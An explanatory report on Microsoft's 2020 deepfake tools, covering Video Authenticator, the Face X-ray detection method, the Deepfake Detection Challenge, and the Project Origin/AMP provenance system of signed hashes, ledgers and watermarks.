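# Microsoft's September 2020 announcement on deepfakes: Video Authenticator and the provenance technology for Project Origin

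## What Microsoft announced on 1 September 2020

On 1 September 2020, two months before the US presidential election, Microsoft announced two technologies for dealing with manipulated photos and videos. Tom Burt, its corporate vice president for customer security and trust, and Eric Horvitz, its chief scientific officer, described them in a company blog post, *New steps to combat disinformation*. One, Video Authenticator, scores how likely a photo or video is to be a deepfake. The other, which Burt and Horvitz gave no product name, lets publishers certify their media so that people who find a file online can check who published it and whether anyone has changed it since.

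The post also covered a quiz, a radio campaign, a rating service for news sites and an international agreement on election interference. Some of these had been running for months, and others were still planned.

### Deepfakes, and two ways of dealing with them

A deepfake is a photo, video or audio file that someone has made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. The best-known kind swaps faces. According to BBC News' *Deepfake detection tool unveiled by Microsoft*, the technique became prominent in early 2018, when a developer wrote software that used many still images of one person and video of another. It generated a new video with the first person's face in place of the second's, with matching expressions and lip movements. Later versions needed fewer photos, and by 2020 some apps could put a user's face into a film clip from a single selfie.

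A cheap fake is misleading media made with ordinary editing instead of AI. Examples include cutting a sentence out of an interview, slowing a speech down until the speaker sounds drunk, and putting a false caption on an old clip. The terms "cheap fake" and "deepfake" describe how something was forged, not how harmful it is. A crude edit can do more damage than a polished deepfake if many more people see it.

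Detection means judging from the media itself whether someone has manipulated or synthesised it. Video Authenticator does this by examining the picture for traces that the forgery process leaves behind. Provenance is verifiable information about who published a piece of media and whether it has changed since. A provenance check relies on a record made by the publisher rather than on such traces. It doesn't establish whether the content is true, since a publisher can also certify a mistaken report. Burt and Horvitz blur detection and provenance a little when they write that their certification technology can "detect manipulated content", because it can only detect a mismatch between a file and the publisher's record of it.

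That record depends on standard cryptography. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. If a single bit of the file changes, so does the hash, so anyone who has the original hash can detect the change. But a forger could alter a video and compute a new hash for it, so the publisher also uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from the original hash. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to produce one. A forger could still generate a pair of keys and claim that they belong to the BBC. A certificate guards against this by tying a key to a named organisation, and it normally comes from a body that the people doing the checking already trust. Web browsers use the same arrangement to confirm that a site belongs to the bank it appears to belong to. Burt and Horvitz mention only hashes and certificates, but signing connects the two, and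 Microsoft's follow-up post, *What can we do?* (2021), describes the publisher as cryptographically signing the file.

### The election and the platforms' rules

The announcement was part of Microsoft's Defending Democracy Program, which the company had started in April 2018. The program's first aims, set out in Microsoft's *Announcing the Defending Democracy Program* (2018), included protecting political campaigns from hackers and making online political advertising more transparent. By 2020 the program, which was mostly conventional computer security, also covered ElectionGuard, a technology for protecting voting, and AccountGuard, a security service for campaigns and others involved in elections.

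The programme paid more attention to deepfakes in the summer of 2020. In mid-July it held three days of roundtables with the Center for an Informed Public, a misinformation research centre at the University of Washington. People from technology companies, the media and universities discussed how synthetic media might affect the election. The centre's *Addressing Deepfakes in the U.S. 2020 Elections* (2020), a notice for an online event on the same subject, gives the event's date as 1 September, the day of Microsoft's post.

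By then, the large social media platforms had written their own rules. Facebook announced its rule first, in January. Owen (2020), writing for Nieman Lab, quoted the two conditions a video had to meet before Facebook would remove it. It had to be edited in ways that an average person wouldn't notice and that would likely mislead viewers into thinking the subject said words they never said, and it had to be a product of AI or machine learning. Twitter announced a broader rule on 4 February, which took effect on 5 March. It would label some doctored photos and videos and, the Los Angeles Times (2020) reported, would probably remove those that might "impact public safety or cause serious harm". TikTok followed on 5 August, when Pappas (2020), in *Combating misinformation and election interference on TikTok*, announced a ban on harmful synthetic or manipulated content, targeting both "shallow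 or deep fakes".

Facebook's new rule wouldn't have covered the most notorious political fake of the previous year, a video that made Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, seem drunk. Facebook had left the video up despite complaints, and Fortune (2020) pointed out that it wasn't technically a deepfake, because its maker hadn't used AI. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Deepfakes and the 2020 Election*, a comparison of the platforms' policies, found that the rule also didn't cover faked actions, only faked words, and that it exempted edits that only left out words or changed their order. Someone could therefore rearrange a politician's sentences to change their meaning without breaking the rule.

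On 30 August, two days before Microsoft's post, Steve Scalise, a Republican leader in the House, shared a video edited to distort Joe Biden's views on defunding the police. The same day, Dan Scavino, the White House social media director, tweeted one in which Biden seemed to fall asleep during a television interview. Hwang and Watts (2020) noted in *Deepfakes are coming for American democracy. Here’s how we can prepare* that both were cheap fakes, and judged that full deepfakes were not yet playing a major role in online discourse. Whoever made the sleeping clip only had to add snoring and footage of a host from a different interview. It had over two million views by the time BBC News reported on Microsoft's announcement.

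Microsoft announced its deepfake detector during an election campaign in which the conspicuous fakes were not deepfakes. Burt and Horvitz didn't claim they were, but they mentioned cheap fakes only once, in a passage on media literacy.

### The Princeton figures

To show the size of the problem, Burt and Horvitz cited Microsoft-supported research by Jacob Shapiro, a professor of politics at Princeton. They wrote that it had catalogued 96 foreign influence campaigns against 30 countries between 2013 and 2019. Of these campaigns, 26% targeted the United States, 93% created original content, 86% amplified existing content, and 74% distorted objectively verifiable facts.

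The post's figure of 96 foreign campaigns is wrong. In *Trends in Online Influence Efforts*, Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt (2020) counted 76 foreign campaigns and 20 domestic ones, in which governments targeted their own citizens, and the post called all of them foreign. The 30 countries and all four percentages refer only to the 76 foreign campaigns, so about 20 campaigns targeted the United States, rather than the 25 a reader would calculate from the post. Trade press articles such as MediaPost's *Microsoft Takes On Deepfakes* repeated the error. The mistake barely affects the general point that such campaigns were common.

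A more serious problem is that the figures measure influence campaigns, not deepfakes. The database covers only coordinated state efforts to affect politics through media channels, with content designed to look as if it came from ordinary people or outlets in the target country. Martin and colleagues were concerned with deception about where content comes from, and some of the campaigns used invented personas to promote true information. "Original content" is similarly broad, and would include an ordinary written post from a fake account. The tactics they report are mostly inexpensive and text-based. Nine in ten foreign campaigns used trolls, half used automated accounts, and just over half used fake accounts. None of the percentages that Burt and Horvitz quoted measures how often campaigns used manipulated video, let alone video made with AI.

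The two subjects overlapped somewhat. BBC News observed that computer-generated photos of faces had already become common in sophisticated foreign campaigns, where they made fake accounts look more authentic. This is a political use of synthetic media, though very different from a fake video of a candidate confessing to a crime.

The data also do not show that new foreign campaigns were still increasing in 2020. They peaked at 18 in 2017, and only three began in 2019, all of them Russian. Shapiro, Martin and Ilhardt (2020), in *Political Influence Through Social Media Is Growing, But Slowly*, called this promising and wrote that the problem was "not yet pervasive". It is probably unwise to rely too heavily on the drop, because campaigns come to light late, often when a platform removes the accounts behind them. Of the 23 foreign campaigns that the researchers added in 2020, 20 had begun before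 2019 but were missing from their first report. They describe their total as a lower bound.

### What existed and what was promised

The oldest part of the package was the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a set of nine non-binding principles that the French president Emmanuel Macron had launched in 2018. The third principle commits supporters to defending elections from interference. Burt and Horvitz wrote that Microsoft, the Alliance for Securing Democracy and the Canadian government had launched an effort in May to lead work on that principle. According to the Alliance, however, it and Microsoft had set up the group in November 2019. The Government of Canada's *Multi-Stakeholder Insights* (2021) dates Canada's part from 26 May 2020. This compendium on countering election interference was one of the collaboration's later products.

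NewsGuard was also already in place. Its journalists rate news websites on nine criteria and show the result as a red or green mark with a longer "nutrition label". Its browser extension usually cost $2.95 a month. Windows Central's *NewsGuard now free on Microsoft Edge as part of expanded partnership* describes a deal from earlier in 2020 that made the extension free for users of Microsoft's Edge browser and gave the Bing search engine access to the ratings. NewsGuard rates outlets, so it can help a reader who follows a link to an unfamiliar site, but it offers little to someone looking at a clip that a politician has posted on Twitter.

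The Spot the Deepfake quiz went live on the day of the post. Microsoft and the Center for an Informed Public built it, with expertise from USA Today and from Sensity, a company that sells deepfake detection. Its ten questions show examples of deepfakes and explain why they exist. Sensity's *Educating Image Forensic Experts on Deepfakes* describes the quiz's main lesson as being that understanding a video's context often matters more than looking closely at it. This advice was sensible and has aged better than a list of visual flaws would have. Microsoft released another quiz in 2024, and GeekWire's *Real or not?* reports that its writer still couldn't reliably tell the real images from the fakes.

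The quiz's reach was modest. The Center for an Informed Public's *CIP Year In Review 2020* (2021) reports more than 25,000 plays by the end of the year, a little over 1% of the number of views the sleeping-Biden clip had collected in a few days. Burt and Horvitz wrote that even a short media literacy lesson helps people identify synthetic media and treat it more cautiously. The number of plays can't show whether this quiz had that effect.

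Microsoft was supporting a radio campaign of public service announcements, due to run on US stations in September and October. The ads would ask Americans to take a "reflective pause" and check that a story came from a reputable news organisation before sharing it. Microsoft's partners were the Radio Television Digital News Association, the Trust Project (a consortium of news organisations that publishes standards for judging news sites) and two groups at the University of Washington. On 19 October the same partners released a set of short videos on Facebook with the same message for people aged 65 and over. According to the Trusted Journalism Partnership's *TrustedJournalism campaign launched to help slow spread of disinformation on social media* (2020), they chose that audience because Facebook users of that age had posted seven times as many articles from false news sites as adults under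 29.

Microsoft had already built Video Authenticator and tested it on a public collection of deepfakes. The AI Foundation, a San Francisco organisation with a commercial and a nonprofit arm, would distribute it through its Reality Defender 2020 programme (RD2020), which had been offering to analyse suspicious videos for campaigns and journalists since November 2019. RD2020 would make the detector available to news outlets and political campaigns, but not to the general public.

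The certification technology was further from use than Video Authenticator, although Burt and Horvitz describe it in the present tense. It consists of a tool in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, that adds hashes and certificates to a file, and a reader that checks them. They write that the reader "can exist as a browser extension or in other forms", but they offered no extension to download and named no publisher that was already certifying its output. The BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and The New York Times had agreed to test the technology with Microsoft in Project Origin, an alliance for tracing news media to its publisher, and to help turn it into a standard that others could adopt. The Trusted News Initiative, a wider group of publishers and social media companies, had "agreed to engage" with it, which committed its members to very little. In February 2021, Microsoft described what Project Origin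 then had as a technical proof of concept.

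## How Video Authenticator looked for deepfakes

According to Burt and Horvitz, Video Authenticator gives its score as a percentage and can score every frame of a video as it plays. The tool looks for the blending boundary, the edge where a forger has merged an altered face into the original picture, and for "subtle fading or greyscale elements" that a person might not notice.

The post calls the percentage both a "percentage chance" and a "confidence score", which are not necessarily the same. If the score were a true probability, about 80 of every 100 frames with a score of 80% would be fake. Machine-learning models often produce scores that are too high or too low, and Microsoft published nothing that would let a journalist check Video Authenticator's scores. It also didn't explain how to turn hundreds of frame scores into a verdict on a whole video. If only a few seconds of a clip score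 highly, the clip might contain a brief face swap, or bad lighting might have caused a run of errors.

Microsoft Research developed the tool with the company's Responsible AI team and AETHER, an internal advisory committee on responsible technology. They built it using FaceForensics++, a public research collection of 1,000 original videos and forgeries made from them with four face-manipulation methods. They tested it on the DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) dataset, a much larger collection that Facebook made for a contest. The post doesn't give the test results, and Popular Science's *Microsoft’s new video authenticator could help weed out dangerous deepfakes* pointed out that Microsoft hadn't shared any numbers for the tool's success rate.

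The missing number matters because detectors often do much worse on fakes that differ from their training data. In *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*, Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues (2020) wrote that models trained on collections as small as FaceForensics++ usually don't generalise to real deepfake videos. They worked at Facebook and had a bigger dataset of their own to promote, but published results from Microsoft's researchers suggest the same.

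### Face X-ray, a likely basis for the tool

Those results are for a method that closely fits the description in Microsoft's post. Li, Bao and colleagues presented it in 2020 at CVPR, a large computer vision conference, in *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection*. Li was at Peking University, and the other six were at Microsoft Research Asia. Face X-ray looks for the blending boundary and draws it as a greyscale image. Its developers trained it on FaceForensics++ and used an early release of the DFDC data as one of their tests.

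Microsoft doesn't seem to have confirmed that Video Authenticator used Face X-ray. The shared wording, datasets and company make this a fairly strong inference, but the product could still have differed from the published method in ways that affected its accuracy.

Most face-manipulation software finds the face in the original picture, generates a new face, and blends it into the picture. Most detectors of the time looked for flaws in the generated face, but these flaws vary from one program to the next. Li and colleagues looked for traces of the blending instead, because most programs shared that step.

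Blending leaves a trace because every image carries a faint pattern from the way it was made. Camera sensors add characteristic noise, and compression leaves regular block-shaped marks. This pattern is fairly uniform within a single photograph. A face pasted in from another source has a different pattern, so the fine pixel statistics change at its edge, even if the colours match well enough to fool a viewer.

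Li and colleagues' 2019 preprint expresses a face swap as a weighted average of two images:

I = M·F + (1 − M)·B

Here I is the finished forgery, F is the new face and B is the original picture, which supplies the background. M is the mask, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where M is 1, the pixel comes entirely from the new face, and where M is 0, it comes entirely from the original picture. Along the edge, the pixels are a mixture. The face X-ray, X, is another image, computed from the mask:

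X = 4·M·(1 − M)

In the background, M is 0, so X is 0, which is black. Well inside the new face, M is 1 and X is again 0. At a pixel that takes a tenth of its value from the new face, M is 0.1 and X is 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36, a dark grey. Where the two images contribute equally, M is 0.5 and X is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, which is white. The result is a pale outline of the pasted region on a black background. An unaltered photo has no mixed pixels, so its X-ray is entirely black. A mask that jumped from 0 to 1 would also give a black image, so the researchers always blur the mask's edge before applying the formula.

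A detector doesn't have the mask, only the finished picture, so a neural network has to estimate the X-ray from the pixels. To train it, Li and colleagues needed a large number of blended images with known masks, and they found that they could make these without any deepfakes:

1. They took a picture of a real face and looked for other real faces with the eyes, nose and mouth in similar positions. From the 100 closest matches, they picked one at random.
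2. They drew a mask around the first face, distorted its shape at random and blurred it. The random shapes were meant to cover different kinds of forgery, including ones that change only the mouth.
3. They adjusted the second face's colours to match the first, and blended the two pictures using the mask.

Since they had made the mask themselves, they could calculate the correct X-ray for every image. The pixels on both sides of the boundary came from real pictures, so the network couldn't do well just by learning the quirks of one deepfake program. A small additional network converts the estimated X-ray into a probability that the picture is a blend. If Video Authenticator did use Face X-ray, its percentage most likely came from this probability.

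It would also mean Microsoft's phrase "greyscale elements" was misleading, because the greyscale image in Face X-ray is the network's output, not part of the fake. BBC News took the phrase to mean greyscale pixels at the edge of the swapped face, and Popular Science wrote of small clusters of pixels without colour information. Both are reasonable readings of the post.

### How well Face X-ray worked

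Li and colleagues used two measures, the area under the curve (AUC) and the equal error rate. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real image. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%. For the equal error rate, an image counts as fake if its score is above a cut-off. A higher cut-off causes fewer false alarms but misses more fakes. The equal error rate is the error rate at the cut-off where the share of real images the detector wrongly flags equals the share of fakes it misses.

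The researchers compared Face X-ray on FaceForensics++ with Xception, a general image classifier that was then among the best deepfake detectors. Trained on one of the dataset's four forgery methods, DeepFakes, Xception had an AUC of 99.38% on that method but 49.13% on another, FaceSwap. Face X-ray, trained only on blends of real faces, had an AUC of 98.52% over all four methods. Huanqiu's Chinese-language article *鉴别假脸 微软Face X-Ray给换脸图像“照X光”* quotes Baining Guo, one of Face X-ray's developers, as saying that it recognised more than 95% of face swaps on average, whether or not the swapping algorithm was known. He may have been referring to results like these.

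The results were weaker on data from other sources. In the comparison below, both detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, and Face X-ray was also trained on the blends of real faces.

| Test data | Xception: AUC | Xception: equal error rate | Face X-ray: AUC | Face X-ray: equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's deepfake dataset | 87.86% | 21.49% | 95.40% | 8.37% |
| Early DFDC data | 48.98% | 50.45% | 80.92% | 27.54% |
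| Celeb-DF | 36.19% | 59.64% | 80.58% | 26.70% |

On the early DFDC data, Xception was no better than guessing. Face X-ray was far better but still misclassified more than a quarter of the images. That result may be the closest thing to a published accuracy figure for Video Authenticator, though Microsoft had time to improve the method before September 2020.

The type of blending may partly explain the difficulty. Li and colleagues trained Face X-ray on images blended by simple weighted averaging. When they tested it on Poisson blending, a technique that smooths the transition between two images, its equal error rate rose from 1.50% to 11.41%. Dolhansky and colleagues used Poisson blending along the edges of the faces in the full DFDC dataset.

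Compression hurt detection more, because it erases the faint patterns that the method depends on. Face X-ray's AUC fell to 87.35% on lightly compressed FaceForensics++ videos and 61.6% on heavily compressed ones. This is a serious weakness in a tool for checking election videos, since social media sites normally compress uploads.

Li and colleagues also acknowledged that the method might fail on a wholly synthetic image, which has no blending boundary. They argued that fakes of people saying or doing things usually required blending, because software could not yet generate a convincing person together with the desired background. Their argument was reasonable in 2019, but it did not cover the computer-generated profile photos that influence campaigns were already using. Searching for face boundaries would also have been of little use against the sleeping-Biden clip, which contained no swapped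 face. About three years after the announcement, Gizmodo wrote that it was unclear how Video Authenticator would perform against newer image generators. If it worked like Face X-ray, it would probably do badly.

Even a much better detector produces mostly false alarms if fakes are rare enough. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 images are fake and that a detector has the 27.54% equal error rate from the DFDC test, used here as an illustration and not as a measurement of Video Authenticator. The detector would catch about 7 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 2,750 of the 9,990 real images, or about 380 real images for every fake it caught.

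A much larger share of flags is correct if people submit only videos they already have some reason to suspect. If 50 of 100 submitted videos were fake, the same error rate would give about 36 correct flags and 14 false alarms. Dolhansky and colleagues similarly write that a score can serve as additional evidence when experts have already selected a video, whereas ordinary traffic may contain fewer than one deepfake for every million real videos. Microsoft's plan to offer the tool to newsrooms and campaigns was closer to the first situation.

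### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

The DFDC contest tested other detectors of the period on the kind of data that Microsoft used for its own test. According to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), Facebook launched the project in September 2019 with Microsoft, several universities and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit of companies and researchers. The contest ran from December to the end of March. It offered $1 million in prizes and drew 2,114 participants, who submitted 35,109 models.

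Facebook had filmed paid actors and swapped their faces with several methods. Entrants received 119,154 ten-second clips for training, of which 100,000 were deepfakes. A public leaderboard then ranked their models on 4,000 other clips. Half of these were fake, none showed anyone from the training set, and some were made with a generation method not used in the training set.

The final ranking used 10,000 clips that the entrants never saw, and half of them were again fake. Half of the clips came from the internet and half from Facebook's own footage. The organisers altered many of them, for example by blurring the picture, lowering the resolution, or adding the dog masks and flower crowns that people use on social media.

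The best model on the public test had an accuracy of 82.56%, but it dropped to 905th place on the hidden test, with about 57%. Selim Seferbekov's model won the hidden test with 65.18%, where guessing would have given 50%. It had come fourth on the public test, with an accuracy of about 82% according to *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021). No entrant reached 70% on the hidden test.

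The winner's average also combines very different results on the two kinds of clip. The organisers ranked models by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily; lower scores are better. A model that answered "50%" to every clip would score about 0.69. Dolhansky and colleagues report that the winning model scored 0.20 on Facebook's footage and 0.66 on the internet clips, hardly better than answering "50%" every time. The models could still tell real videos from fakes to some extent, since the best AUC on the internet clips was 73.4%. But their percentages were unreliable on those clips, which matters because Video Authenticator gave its users a percentage.

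Burt and Horvitz wrote that Microsoft had tested Video Authenticator on the DFDC dataset, but did not specify which part. A good result on Facebook's own footage would have been weak evidence of how well the tool worked on videos from the internet. The contest is not direct evidence about Face X-ray either, because, according to Meta, none of the top models used forensic clues such as sensor noise, which helps make a blending boundary detectable.

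### Access and later history

Microsoft initially released Video Authenticator only through the AI Foundation's RD2020 programme, which was to provide it free. BBC News reported that the aim was to stop bad actors from getting the code and using it to train their deepfake generators to evade detection. The concern is realistic because developers commonly train generators against a second network that detects fakes, and someone with a copy of a good detector can use it as that second network.

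An attacker may not even need the code. Leibowicz and colleagues point out that anyone who can query a detector without limit can keep submitting slightly different versions of a fake until one passes. This would take about 1,000 attempts on average against a detector that is 99.9% accurate. The more people can use a detector, the easier it becomes to evade, a problem they call the detection dilemma. But they also warn that tight restrictions could leave journalists and civil society groups in poorer countries with little access to detectors.

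A visible score makes such an attack easier because it shows the attacker whether each small change has helped. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report that Horvitz co-wrote, recommends giving detectors only to trusted partners, limiting the number of queries and withholding confidence scores. Microsoft restricted access to Video Authenticator in 2020, but contrary to this later advice, the tool displayed a percentage for every frame.

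The AI Foundation said at the launch of the RD2020 programme that each uploaded video would get an automated report from several detection algorithms within minutes. Forensic researchers and fact-checkers would then examine the video if the software had found manipulation or given an uncertain result. This manual review would have caught many false alarms. It would have been less useful against a fake that every algorithm classified as authentic with high confidence, because such a video didn't qualify for review.

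In autumn 2020, the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) told US election reporters to try Video Authenticator on sophisticated deepfakes. There appears to be no public record of how many reporters or campaigns did so, how many files they checked, or whether the tool ever exposed a fake. There may have been few deepfakes to find. Ben Colman, chief executive of the detection company Reality Defender, says in Biometric Update's *Reality Defender integrates deepfake detection into ZeroFox platform* that the company started as a nonprofit research project before the election and soon realised that "there were no deepfakes in the 2020 election". His claim is probably too sweeping, but it fits what Hwang and Watts had observed that summer.

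It is unclear what happened to Video Authenticator after that. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of chatbots' answers to security questions, still lists it as an example of the "currently available" tools that a good answer might recommend. The list doesn't include instructions for obtaining it, so it is weak evidence that the tool is still available.

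## How the provenance technology was meant to work

Burt and Horvitz gave only an outline of the certification technology, in which an Azure tool adds hashes and certificates, and a reader checks them. They did not explain how a browser could check a video that is still downloading, or what happens when a social media site compresses it.

Microsoft's researchers had already worked on both problems. The paper *AMP* (England, Malvar and colleagues, 2020) describes a system called Authentication of Media via Provenance (AMP), which Horvitz helped design. The Project Origin partners then wrote a joint paper for the 2020 International Broadcasting Convention, *Multi-Stakeholder Media Provenance Management to Counter Synthetic Media Risks in News Publishing* (Aythora, Burke-Agüero and colleagues). It explains that Origin used AMP for its provenance service.

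### One video from publication to playback

Suppose the BBC wants to certify a ten-minute news video. For a photo, a single hash of the whole file would be enough. But a browser starts playing a video after downloading a few seconds of it, and can't compute the hash of the whole file until it has the last byte. AMP therefore divides the video into chunks and hashes each one. England and colleagues assume ten-second chunks when they estimate the system's workload, so this video would have 60 hashes.

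AMP's publishing tools put the hashes, in order, into a manifest, along with details such as the publisher's name, the title and a copyright notice. The BBC signs the manifest with its secret key. One signature protects all 60 hashes, because changing any of them would invalidate it. The alliance behind the system would check the BBC's identity and issue its certificate. The BBC could then issue certificates to its own bureaus or reporters. England and colleagues expected the companies that already issue certificates for secure websites to take over the alliance's part of this work.

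Next, the BBC registers the manifest on a ledger, a shared record that participants can add to but not rewrite, and gets a signed receipt. It uploads the manifest to a public database and publishes the video.

When someone plays the video, a browser extension hashes the chunks and searches the database for a manifest with the same hashes. It checks the BBC's signature and the ledger's receipt. If everything matches, it shows a green check mark, and the viewer can click it to see who published the video. Otherwise the icon stays blank.

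Microsoft built an extension that did this for YouTube videos. It needed no changes to YouTube's player, but it had to download a second copy of the video because the player requests data in pieces that vary with connection speed and don't line up with AMP's chunks.

A two-hour film would have 720 hashes, and a browser using a plain list would need all of them before it could check anything. For video files that carry their own manifest, AMP can use a Merkle tree instead. The publisher hashes the chunk hashes in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash is left. The 60 hashes of the BBC video shrink to 30, 15, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The manifest needs only that final hash. Each chunk arrives with at most six other hashes, enough for the browser to recompute the final hash. If a viewer skips to the eighth minute, the browser can check that chunk immediately.

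### What the ledger adds

The BBC's signature already shows that the BBC approved the video. The ledger adds a history that no single member of the alliance could secretly rewrite. It stores only the manifest's hash and the publisher's signature over that hash and the copyright notice, not the video or the manifest itself. Anyone can check a receipt with the ledger's public key, without contacting the ledger.

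AMP does not stop two publishers from signing the same video, but the history could help settle disputes. England and colleagues suggest that a browser could accept only the oldest manifest. They also included the copyright notice because it would make false manifests easier to pursue in court.

They expected up to a billion new entries a day, an average of 11,575 a second. In their test, seven servers in one Azure region recorded 30,013 entries a second, with an average delay of 164 milliseconds. With the servers split between the eastern United States and western Europe, the rate was about the same and the delay rose to 248 milliseconds. The ledger could therefore handle about 2.6 times the expected average, although traffic would exceed that average at busy times.

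Their estimate for the database is less convincing. They assumed that 10,000 publishers would each upload 100 ten-minute videos a day, and that each video would have 99 re-encoded copies. This produces 22 billion original chunks a year, or 2.2 trillion with the copies. They calculated that an index of all the chunks would take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on one machine. But at their figure of 64 bytes per chunk, 1.4 terabytes covers only the originals. With the copies, the index would take up about 140 terabytes and need more than one machine. The design would still work, since an index of hashes is easy to divide among many machines.

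### Why the data doesn't stay with the video

If someone alters only one second of the BBC's video, one of the 60 hashes no longer matches, and the other 59 still do. None of the 60 match if a social media site compresses the untampered video to save bandwidth, because compression changes the bytes even though the video looks almost the same to a viewer.

Real forgeries would usually break all 60 as well, because editing software normally re-encodes a video when saving it. AMP's simplest method also cuts files at fixed byte positions, so a single byte inserted near the start would shift every later chunk. Matching hashes can show that a file is exactly what the BBC published, but a mismatch can't show whether the cause was a forger or an ordinary upload.

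This is a problem for the claim by Burt and Horvitz that the hashes and certificates stay with the content as metadata "wherever it travels online". Even if the metadata survived compression, which it often doesn't, its hashes would describe the old file. Aythora and colleagues, who included Horvitz, warned that re-encoding can remove certificates from a file's metadata. England and colleagues built their database partly because sites such as YouTube stream videos without their manifests. The post's claim is better read as a goal than as a description of how the internet worked in 2020.

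Provenance data still doesn't reliably survive being uploaded to social media. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 images and videos from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube on 21 September 2026, leaving out formats that a site didn't accept. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signs of their origin, but most of these signs were gone when the researchers downloaded the posts from the sites that allowed it. The sites had nevertheless labelled 36 of the 59 uploads as AI-generated, so they may well read provenance data on arrival and then discard it. The test was small and used AI-generated files rather than certified news, but a news publisher's metadata would have to pass through the same upload systems.

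### Databases, re-encoded copies and watermarks

One of AMP's three remedies for these problems was a database. If a video had lost its manifest, the browser could use the hash of a chunk to find the manifest there. This worked only if the chunk was unchanged, so it didn't help with compressed videos.

When a company compresses a video, AMP lets it create and sign a new manifest containing the copy's hashes and a pointer to the BBC's original manifest. A publisher can also prepare several versions for different screens and connection speeds and certify them all itself. This works for videos on the publisher's own website, but a social media site that makes its own versions would still have to take part in AMP.

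The new manifest also requires more trust in the distributor, because AMP doesn't check that the copy is faithful to the original. A dishonest distributor could sign a forgery and point to a genuine BBC manifest. England and colleagues let browsers and the alliance decide whose copies to accept. The signature would at least show who had made the false claim.

The last remedy is a watermark, a faint pattern that the publisher adds to the picture or sound. It contains an identifier for the video, the address of the publisher's online service and a signature covering both. Because the pattern is in the content rather than the metadata, it can survive compression. A browser that finds no matching manifest can read the watermark and query the publisher's service about the original.

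England and colleagues call the watermark "fragile" because it was meant to stay readable after minor changes but be destroyed by heavier editing, such as replacing part of a video. That requires a dividing line between harmless and harmful edits, which may not exist. Aythora and colleagues acknowledge that shallow fakes (their term for cheap fakes), such as a slowed-down recording of a politician's speech, can involve nearly the same technical changes as legitimate processing.

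The watermark's signature is also weaker than the manifest's because it covers the identifier and the address but not the video. Reading the watermark requires no secret key, so a forger could probably extract a genuine one and insert it into a fake, where its signature would still be valid. Young and colleagues describe moving a watermark from one file to another as difficult but not impossible. To detect such a fake, AMP would have to rely on comparing the video with the publisher's original, which is much harder to automate than comparing two hashes.

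The published watermark test covered only sound. England and colleagues inserted watermarks into the audio of four YouTube videos and measured the distortion on a scale from 0 (none) to −4 (severe). The average scores ranged from −0.74 to −1.51. The researchers concluded that there was no audible distortion, though on this scale −1 normally means a difference that listeners can hear but don't find annoying. The test didn't check whether the watermarks survived compression.

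Some newer evidence suggests that watermarks last longer than metadata. In the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, the signs that survived uploading were those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could find. Google's tool checks for SynthID, an invisible watermark.

### What a green check mark proves

A successful check proves that the holder of a particular certificate signed the manifest and that the video matches it. If the alliance issued the certificate properly and nobody has stolen the key, the viewer knows which organisation published the video and that it hasn't changed since.

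Like any provenance check, Origin's doesn't establish whether a video is true, and Aythora and colleagues wanted the display to distinguish provenance from truth. Origin's chain also starts at publication, not at the camera, so if the BBC bought faked footage and broadcast it, the footage would get a green check mark. Viewers would still have to rely on the BBC's editorial standards.

A genuine video with a false caption would pass too. Someone could post an old BBC report from one war and claim that it showed another, without altering the file. The manifest might help a viewer who clicked on the mark and saw the date. Research by The New York Times similarly found that familiar details such as date, location and source did more to build trust in a photo than technical descriptions of how someone had verified it.

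If a video has no valid manifest, the viewer learns very little. The file might be a forgery, a compressed copy of a real report, or the work of a small newspaper that has never heard of Project Origin. Aythora and colleagues expected most media to lack a valid manifest at first, so they wanted a neutral signal for it. A warning would have cast suspicion on most online media, including the work of publishers who couldn't afford to take part. They also wanted a recognised organisation to be able to vouch for footage without identifying a reporter who might be in danger.

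The neutral signal would not warn viewers about altered video. If Project Origin had been running in August 2020 and the television station had signed its interview, the sleeping-Biden clip would have lost the station's green check mark and looked like any other unsigned clip on Twitter. The system would have helped people who already expected a mark and noticed that it was missing. England and colleagues thought it would make sense to point out missing authentication once most media had it, but they expected that to take years.

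Microsoft's *Project Origin*, a web page for a general audience, shows green and red seals, with red for tampered media. The browser can show a red seal if an altered file still carries its old manifest, because it can detect that the file and manifest don't match. A forger can avoid the red seal by deleting the manifest.

### From three projects to C2PA

Project Origin began as three separate efforts. AMP started after the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2019, where the director of a news organisation watched several deepfakes with Horvitz and asked him what could be done. According to Microsoft, Horvitz sketched a system that combined watermarks with strong security and a record of permitted changes, and recruited colleagues to develop it. The BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada were running their own provenance project, and The New York Times had one for news photos.

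The groups learned of one another through discussions, many of them at events organised by the Partnership on AI. Aythora and colleagues single out a meeting in London in May 2019. Microsoft brought AMP to the alliance, The New York Times brought its research on readers, and the BBC brought a browser extension that compared a video's sound with audio fingerprints of the original. An audio fingerprint summarises how a recording sounds, so unlike a hash it can still match after compression.

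They agreed that detection would work only for a while and that provenance was the better long-term investment. By February 2021 they had the proof of concept. A publisher signed a digital fingerprint of a video and registered it on the ledger, which returned a receipt. The viewer's browser or video player then checked the ledger and showed whether the video was certified.

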